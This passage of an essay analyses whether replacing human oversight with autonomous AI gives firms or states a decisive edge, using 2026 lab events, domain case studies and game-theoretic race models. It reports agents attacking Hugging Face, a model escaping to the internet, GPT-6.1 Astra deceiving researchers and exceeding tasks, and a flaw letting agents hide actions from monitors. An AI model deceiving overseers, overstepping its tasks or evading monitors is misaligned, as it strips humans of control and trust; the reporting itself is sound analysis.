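In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, delayed some of their most important work because their agents had misbehaved. They had to weigh the harm from errors against the harm from delay, although they weren't deciding whether to dismiss a reviewer.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. It started that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

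Late in September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026). In testing, however, it reportedly tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. In an earlier test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target, OpenAI recorded a rate of 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and 0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra. Error rates evidently don't fall with every new model, and a good result on one test may not carry over to the next release.

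The shelving is good evidence that the brake can work under pressure. OpenAI gave up a flagship release while competing closely with Anthropic, though no law required it to. But the delay was shorter than the three months or so that METR's horizon has recently taken to double. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after the shelving and a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

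Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Any effect on its overall pace is hard to see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR didn't isolate the effect of the pause.

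The safeguards have lasted longer than the pauses. OpenAI cut off internet access for the models it was training and expanded its automated monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. People are therefore on the loop, supervising software that does most of the checking.

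The monitoring software also has faults. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

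The events of 2026 therefore look more like short delays than a lasting return to human approval. Errors could remain a reason to keep people if the loss from each error grew faster than errors became rarer. If the error rate q fell from 1 to 0.2 per cent while the loss per error L rose from $10,000 to $100,000, the value of the dispatcher's review would rise from $60 to $120. The August pause partly fits this pattern, because OpenAI was also responding to early signs that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, at which a single failure could do far more damage. But GPT-6.2 Astra reached the same level, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), and OpenAI released it with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

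## Where removing people is decisive and where it is not

A freight company that dismisses its dispatchers at the right moment may earn more than its rivals without gaining any power over them. Whether the extra profit turns into power depends on the kind of contest. Four questions help to separate the cases:

- **Does reaction time decide the contest?** If the fastest response wins, an actor that waits for a person loses every time.
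- **Is the outcome cheap to check?** If a computer can recognise a good result, the owner doesn't need a human reviewer.
- **Do physical steps, trust or law set the pace?** If so, faster decisions barely speed up the whole job.
- **Does a lead compound?** If being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead, a small advantage can become a decisive one.

The answers to the first three questions mostly determine how much an actor gains by removing people. Only compounding explains how that gain could grow until rivals can't resist it.

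### High-frequency trading

High-frequency traders make money by reacting to price changes before anyone else. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, including those from traders who arrived too late. They found about one such race a minute for each large company's shares, and races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, at least 20,000 times as long, so a firm that required human approval for each trade would never win.

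Six firms won more than 80 per cent of the races, but the average race was worth only about £2. The races cost other investors roughly 0.005 per cent of what they traded, or £50 on a £1 million order. A pension fund whose managers spend a week discussing a purchase can afford that and continue as before.

The lead also does not compound. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, tracked price gaps between two closely related American securities. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, yet the profit from each one hardly changed. Traders had to spend more on speed to earn the same profit. Their rivals could buy similar equipment, and no signal can travel faster than light.

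Market rules limit the damage too. Besides the automatic limits that followed losses like Knight Capital's, exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far. The exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second to reduce the advantage of speed. These rules limit the fastest firms without restoring human approval of trades. Air defence and cyber conflict also reward fast reactions, but states at war have nothing like an exchange that can halt the fighting.

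### How the human stopped helping at chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Comparable tools had made the players more equal, as supporters of a balanced augmentation world would hope.

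In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online chess tournament that allowed any mix of people and machines. They used three ordinary computers and beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed the win to their skill at directing the machines. For some years afterward, a person who knew when to distrust a chess program could still improve its play.

That contribution shrank as the programs improved. By 2017 a program playing without human help could win such a tournament. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think about each move, nearly all games now end in draws. So a slow contest doesn't preserve the human's role if the machine has better judgement. Chess results are also very easy to check, which lets programs learn by playing millions of games against themselves.

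About 20 years passed between Deep Blue's victory and the point where a human partner added almost nothing to a chess program. Nobody came to dominate chess by removing the human, because anyone can download one of the strongest programs for free. Professional players kept their careers because tournaments forbid computer help and spectators want to watch people.

### When a person and an AI do better together

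A human partner improves an AI's results only by changing them, and only if the good changes outweigh the bad ones. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. A doctor overrules it on 80 scans and is right on 30 of them. The doctor has corrected 30 errors and added 50, so the pair gets 120 wrong. If a better AI makes only ten errors, the doctor can correct at most ten, so eleven mistaken changes would make the pair worse than the AI alone.

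*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Teams tended to outperform the better one when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved deciding between options, and teams did better at creating content such as text and images. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and most of the experiments didn't give people time to learn how to work with them.

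In an MIT experiment, giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though the AI was more accurate than two-thirds of them. Autor and Manyika explain that the doctors often overruled the AI's confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones. The AI also couldn't use the medical histories that the doctors had, or discuss a disagreement with them.

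More recent medical work has found better ways to divide the labour. Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared doctors and five AI models on 2,133 written cases. Combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of either group alone, because doctors and models made different mistakes. The researchers merged the diagnoses with a formula, and no doctor had to approve an AI's answer, so the result supports keeping human opinions as an input but not necessarily keeping a human in the loop.

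A Swedish breast cancer screening trial went further towards removing people. The AI scored each scan, and one radiologist instead of the usual two read those it scored as low-risk. Results published in 2025, covering about 106,000 women, showed that this approach detected 29 per cent more cancers and reduced reading work by 44 per cent. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it didn't measure how much the remaining radiologist added.

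### Domains with a slower clock

AI can shorten the search for a drug without shortening the trials that follow. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That was well above the industry's usual rate. About 40 per cent passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works in patients, and this was similar to the rate for other drugs. The sample was small, but it suggests that AI had not removed the industry's main bottleneck. A company that dismissed all its chemists would still have to recruit patients, wait for months and satisfy a regulator.

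In litigation, judges and opponents control most of the timetable. An American federal civil case that goes to trial typically takes around three years to reach it. If drafting accounted for three months of that, an instant drafting system would save about 8 per cent of the time. A lawyer must also sign the documents and answer for them. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. An automated firm's advantage would come from taking on far more cases at once, and the courts would have to deal with the extra work.

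Builders have to wait for deliveries, inspectors and concrete, which engineers usually test for strength after 28 days. Goolsbee and Syverson (2023), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that output per construction worker was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970. That period predates modern AI but includes decades of improvement in design software. Factories are easier to automate than building sites, but an owner can still automate one too early. Autor and Manyika describe a General Motors plant in Saginaw, Michigan, which opened in 1984 with robots so that it would need few workers. The robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and sprayed paint on one another, and the company closed the plant in 1992.

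Robots can partly take over the slow steps in laboratory science. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous work. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had not discovered any new material. The robots had sped up the experiments, but experts still had to work out what the samples were.

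These domains could speed up if regulators accept simulated evidence or robots become more capable. For now, an actor that removes its people in one of them will probably save money but not gain a large lead over its rivals.

### AI research and the lead that might compound

AI research is different because its product is also one of its tools. Researchers write code, run experiments and compare scores, and a computer can check many of the results. A developer with better AI may therefore build its next system sooner and use that system to build the one after it.

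Anthropic has published an index of how much of this work its Claude models do. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human in the loop. At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached this level on 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It had not reached level 5 in any area. Anthropic rated its own work, with the help of its own models, so the rise is probably more informative than the exact percentage.

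The supervision is thin in places. About 30,000 agents worked on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment. Software checked their actions and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reached a person.

In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Even so, the median OpenAI researcher's daily AI use rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart from the company's report reproduced in Willison (2026).

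People are now a measurable bottleneck in this work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. If the agents never had to wait, a session would take a fifth as long. Anthropic's total output would rise less than fivefold, because employees already run several sessions at once and some of the agents' questions prevent mistakes. There is still a strong incentive to let agents continue without an answer.

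#### How much faster the research has become

METR spent 11 weeks on its estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

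Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Staff may have overestimated the benefit, and much of their extra work may have mattered little or had to wait for computing power.

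Most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training. An earlier METR experiment had a similar result. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR asked six AI models to improve on a recent record and let them spend up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions, whereas people had achieved a 1 per cent improvement for roughly every $2,500 of work.

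Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The contest was a hard test because people had already found most of the easy improvements, and newer models may be able to find harder ones. But in 2026 a developer that dismissed its researchers would probably have fallen behind one that kept them.

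#### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A faster pace doesn't necessarily compound. If one developer works at twice its rival's pace for three years, it makes six years of progress against the rival's three. If its pace instead doubles every year, to two, four and then eight times its rival's, it makes 14 years of progress.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would speed up without any extra people or computing power. They call the efficiency of AI algorithms A, the rate at which researchers improve it Ȧ, and the capability of the resulting AI C. Efficiency here means how little computing a developer needs to train a model of a given capability. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if

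ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term measures the effect of past progress on further progress. It is usually well below 1 because the easiest ideas are found first. The product represents the feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find better algorithms.

The economists used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's benchmark results into one score. They estimate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The actual figure since the launch of coding agents has been about 9 per cent. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. That would nearly double research productivity at 15 per cent a point, but multiply it by only about 1.5 at 9 per cent.

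They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they think the loops are strengthening. The 9 per cent comes from a rough calculation based partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity. A shortage of human judgement, computing power or data could also weaken the loop later. AI might get much better at research on AI algorithms without getting much better at other valuable work. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists add that the evidence for these bottlenecks isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

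Cotra (2026) is more worried. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she reads METR's findings as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace because of AI. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had passed an early-warning threshold, though it agrees that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

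Doubling the pace once is compatible with either view. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a developer's progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and that rapid progress can also occur without self-amplification. To tell whether progress is self-amplifying, outsiders would need to know how much each generation of AI helps build the next, and developers publish little of that data.

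For one developer to pull away, its rivals must also be unable to copy what it learns. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly for this reason. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it might hand others "a roadmap" to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He evidently expects a developer's lead to depend partly on secrecy, but leaks, departing staff and independent discovery can all undermine it.

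### From advantage to power

| Domain | Reaction time decides? | Cheap to check? | Physical steps, trust or law set the pace? | Lead compounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Yes | Yes | Rules limit losses | No, rivals match it |
| Chess | Only in fast games | Yes | Tournament rules protect human play | No, strong programs are free |
| Freight | Sometimes, for quotes | Partly | Yes, roads and drivers | Perhaps, through size |
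| Medicine | Rarely | Often slow and costly | Yes | Weakly |
| Litigation | No | Partly | Yes | Weakly |
| Construction | No | Partly | Yes | Weakly |
| Laboratory science | No | Varies widely | Yes | Perhaps, through discoveries |
| AI research | No | Often | Partly, through computing power | Possibly |

An advantage therefore does not always grow into power. Removing people decides who wins a trading race, but the prize is small and limited. In medicine or construction, removing people may save money, but other steps in the work still limit what the owner gains. Some advantages could still grow through ordinary business means like buying rivals or signing up most of the customers, but these depend on money and market rules as much as on autonomy.

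AI research could be the exception, because a developer that got far enough ahead could use its systems in many other domains at once. Very few companies and states have the computing power to try, so a small firm that removes its staff is unlikely to gain such a lead. A developer could also gain much of that lead while its researchers still choose the projects and approve the results, so a rule requiring human involvement would not be enough to prevent it.

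## Whether mutual restraint survives a single defector

Two freight companies may both dismiss their dispatchers even though each would prefer that every company keep them. Each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do and how much it would lose by guessing wrong. Game theorists study such choices with payoff tables, in which a higher number means a better result for the actor receiving it.

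### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

In this table, each company either keeps its dispatchers ("restrains") or lets its system act alone ("automates"). Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A automates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B restrains, A gets 5 by automating and 3 by restraining. If B automates, A gets 1 by automating and 0 by restraining. The same is true for B, so both automate and end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. A promise of restraint from B doesn't help, because if A believes it, A gains 2 points by automating, compared with 1 point if A expects B to automate.

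Suppose a lone defector loses 2.5 points, perhaps because a regulator fines it or because an accident drives its customers to the rival that still has dispatchers.

| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A automates** | 2.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should still automate if it expects B to automate, but it now does better to restrain if B restrains. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase a hare alone. If A thinks B will restrain with probability t, A's expected payoff is 3t from restraining and 2.5t + (1 − t) from automating, so A does better to restrain if t is greater than 2/3.

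For a penalty of F points, the required trust is 1/(F − 1). A penalty of 2 or less therefore leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, while a penalty of 3 lowers the required trust to a half and a penalty of 5 lowers it to a quarter. A regulator that catches only half of all defectors has to double the penalty to get the same effect.

The result also depends on who bears the harm from accidents. If every company that automates loses 2.5 points to accidents, whatever its rival does, mutual automation is worth −1.5 and restraint is always the better choice. If automation is dangerous only when both sides do it, as when two autonomous air defences might start a war by mistake, the game may turn into "chicken". For example, if a lone defector still gets 5 but mutual automation is worth −1, a state whose rival has automated does better to keep its officers and get 0 than to automate too.

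### How many defectors it takes

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973. It is a strategy that a few newcomers who play differently can't displace once nearly everyone uses it. Write E(S, T) for the payoff to a player of S who meets a player of T. S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy T, either

- E(S, S) > E(T, S), or
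- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

Mutual restraint survives a lone defector in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Restrainers get 3 points from one another in both games, while a lone defector gets 2.5 in the stag hunt and 5 in the prisoner's dilemma. If 100 companies each play every other company and one defects by automating, the 99 restrainers average 2.97 points, so in the stag hunt they have no reason to copy the defector. They should start copying it only when about a third of the companies have automated.

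A small group is less protected against a single defector. If one of three neighbouring states automates, only half of each remaining state's rivals are still restraining. That is below the required two-thirds, so each does better by automating too (1.75 points on average instead of 1.5). With four freight companies, one defector leaves the others exactly at the threshold, and with five or more, restraint survives. The defector hurts itself in every case, since its payoff falls from 3 to 2.5. But it may misjudge its interests, or it may value autonomy more than the others do, as Gwern expects some actors will.

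Automation is evolutionarily stable in both games. Once every company has automated, one that rehires its dispatchers gets 0 while the rest get 1. Restraint would return in the stag hunt only if more than two-thirds of the companies rehired their dispatchers at about the same time.

When a player has no idea what the other will do, the safer choice is the risk-dominant strategy, which does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either option. In the stag hunt above, the payoffs for restraint add up to 3 + 0 = 3 and those for automation to 2.5 + 1 = 3.5, so automation is risk-dominant even though both sides prefer mutual restraint. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes mutual defection as the risk-dominant outcome of stag hunts in general, but this is true only for some payoffs. With a penalty above 3, restraint would be risk-dominant.

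All of this assumes the players choose only once. Companies that compete for years can start with restraint and then copy their rival's last move. Against such a company, a permanent defector in the prisoner's dilemma gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, while a restrainer gets 3 every time. Permanent defection gains nothing over restraint if the chance of another round is always at least one half. The copying that critics expect to destroy a balanced world may therefore also deter the first defector, but only if rivals notice the defection and the defector can't win outright before they respond.

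### A race with a prize at the end

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a contest that one developer can win outright. Two developers work through a series of steps towards a large final prize. A safe developer takes precautions, which require money and time. An unsafe one skips them and works s times as fast, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its own payoff. The unsafe developer can stand in for an actor that switches to autonomous AI, because removing people also gives up protection against errors in exchange for speed.

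When the prize is much larger than the income earned along the way, a developer's payoffs are proportional to these:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two safe developers finish together and share the prize. An unsafe developer beats a safe one and takes the whole prize, unless a disaster occurs. The factor s appears because the model measures payoffs per unit of time, so finishing sooner is worth more.

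Both developers do better when both are safe than when both are unsafe if 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which means that p must be above 1 − 1/s. Safety is risk-dominant only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). Between these values, restraint is collectively best but the population doesn't settle on it. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and for s = 1.5 it runs from 0.33 to 0.78. The same payoffs imply that safe developers can resist a single unsafe newcomer only if p is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 for s = 1.5. This threshold lies inside the dilemma zone, so the zone contains both of the games described above.

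| Disaster risk at s = 1.5 | Kind of game | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | No dilemma | Both are unsafe, and both gain from it |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Prisoner's dilemma | One unsafe newcomer displaces safety |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Stag hunt, unsafe is risk-dominant | Safety resists one newcomer but tends to lose in the long run |
| Above 0.78 | Stag hunt, safe is risk-dominant | Safety tends to win |

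In a long-run simulation, 100 virtual developers usually copied more successful ones and occasionally tried something new. Unsafe developers dominated when the disaster risk was 0.6, and safe ones when it was 0.9. Adding developers who start out safe and then copy their rival did not change the risk levels at which each group dominated, because retaliation comes too late when an unsafe rival is about to win the prize.

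More competitors make restraint harder because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins the race. This is close to the simplest form of the defector argument. With five developers, the dilemma zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94.

The results change if the prize is distant and most of the money comes from ordinary sales along the way. Safe and conditionally safe developers then do well unless disasters are unlikely, and an unsafe developer's chance of getting caught matters more than its speed. A freight market looks more like this slow contest because it has no finish line, while a race to build superintelligence looks more like the fast one.

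#### What the model leaves out

In the model, the developers are equally capable, choose between only two levels of safety and gain the same speed by being unsafe. In the main version, a disaster harms only the unsafe developer, although the thresholds in the fast race stay the same if it also harms the safe one. The model leaves out everyone except the developers, which matters a great deal when "unsafe" stands in for "autonomous".

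In the tender example, the speed gain (s) from dropping the manager's review rose from 1.2 to 6.6 times as AI improved. This moved the dilemma zone from disaster probabilities of 0.17–0.72 to 0.85–0.95. At the higher speed, mutual autonomy is therefore the better collective outcome in the model even with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. It would presumably be worse for dispatchers who lost their jobs and bystanders hit by lorries. Even where the model has no dilemma, competition could still end augmentation, and the competitors would prefer that outcome.

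#### How people play it

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a version of the race in pairs. In each round, each player chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more. Every unsafe move added to the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

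Players were about equally unsafe when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and when it was 90 per cent, although the researchers had expected them to play more safely at the higher risk. A separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had made one in the round before. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

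The researchers had not planned the analyses behind these later findings, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. Paid volunteers in a short game may also behave differently from company boards. Still, the results fit the idea that one defection prompts another, and they suggest that warnings about danger may do less to preserve restraint than evidence that rivals are holding back.

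### Which game the great powers are playing

Much of the work on racing concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The main dispute is whether a government that knew the dangers would still race if its rival held back.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the teams' "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as disaster.

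Their formulas give the following disaster risks if the largest possible gap in capability counts for twice as much as abandoning all precautions:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Competition can leave every team worse off. Five teams that know nothing about capabilities each take 40 per cent of full precautions and expect a payoff of 0.08, but each would expect 0.2 if all of them took full precautions. Knowing about capabilities usually increases the danger, because a team that knows it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to take fewer precautions. This complicates arms control, because each side needs to see that the other is complying. Ideally, inspectors would confirm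 compliance without revealing how close a rival was to winning.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

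In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the other side has more than a one-in-nine chance of showing restraint too, a much lower threshold than the two-thirds in the earlier stag hunt. They therefore think checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still work. However, the 10 reflects their view of the stakes and was not measured.

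They also describe a government that would race anyway. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds one. To change its mind, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

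*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) turns the disagreement into a question about one number, C, the harm from losing control of superintelligence on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. In the paper's model, two states each either race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Which of the model's four "worlds" applies depends on C and on how far one state is ahead.

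The ranges below follow from their formulas when the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about the technology. In the last column, the leader's advantage is slightly larger than the boost from racing.

| World | What the states do | C for equal rivals | C with a clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
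| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.35 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In subversion, one side defects and the other doesn't copy it. The laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing against a paused leader. The leader is still more likely to win than to lose, and racing too would raise the risk of catastrophe from about 6 to 15 per cent. It therefore prefers to stay careful, even though mutual restraint has ended.

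A state that "pauses" in this model can still win the race, so pausing resembles slow and careful development more than a full stop. The model also assumes that both states have the same view of C and choose only once, whereas real governments could change course during the race.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, and cite opinion polls, warnings from scientists and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. This evidence suggests concern, but it hardly shows that a president would put C at 1, 4 or 9. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Aguirre and another co-author are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

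The facts of a situation may not settle which game it is. For *GT-HARMBENCH*, a test of AI models, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 match entries in a database of AI risks to six standard games. Each risk that involved strategic choices fitted three games on average. In one scenario, set up as a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Across all 490 prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. If governments came to rely on AI advisers, their restraint might depend partly on which model they used.

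### From superintelligence to ordinary autonomy

The case for treating the race to superintelligence as a stag hunt depends on a disaster so large that even the winner would regret racing. A freight company that replaces its dispatchers with AI risks spoiled fish and angry customers, which gives it far less reason to hold back, so a penalty would have to come from outside. Autonomous air defences fall in between, because an accidental war would hurt the state that automated as well as its neighbours.

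Limits on everyday autonomy are also harder to check. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on superintelligence could work because such a project would stand out from ordinary AI and a state wouldn't yet depend on it. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail because its civilian and military uses look almost the same and both are widespread. A rule that a person must approve each action applies to these ordinary systems.

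An actor deciding whether to keep its augmented humans or replace them with autonomous AI has to consider how likely its rivals are to keep theirs, how much a lone defector would gain, and whether the others would have time to respond to a defection. If there is time, the actor can promise restraint on the condition that its rivals do the same.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) added voluntary safety agreements to their race model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers can agree before the race to be safe, and one that breaks the agreement may suffer a penalty that slows it down. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but a partner whose commitment is conditional is then free to be unsafe too. These agreements made safe development more common in the dilemma zone. But when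 punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and cheated anyway.

Two AI companies have made conditional choices of this kind. One is Anthropic, which used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in a new version that took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

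This condition resembles the position of the leader in Subversion, which can be careful because it is well ahead. Two equally advanced developers could both follow the rule without having to pause, because neither would have the lead it requires. If each promised to pause provided the other did too, they could at least stop together.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside specialists as evaluators, without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). One company's restraint made it easier for the other to follow, as in a stag hunt.

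But admitting evaluators probably slows a developer much less than keeping a person in every decision, so the matched pledges are weak evidence that either company would give up a large advantage. Neither pledge limits what the companies' AI may do without approval. The evaluators could still support a later agreement if each company let them tell the other whether it was complying.

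## Whether competing firms can keep their workers

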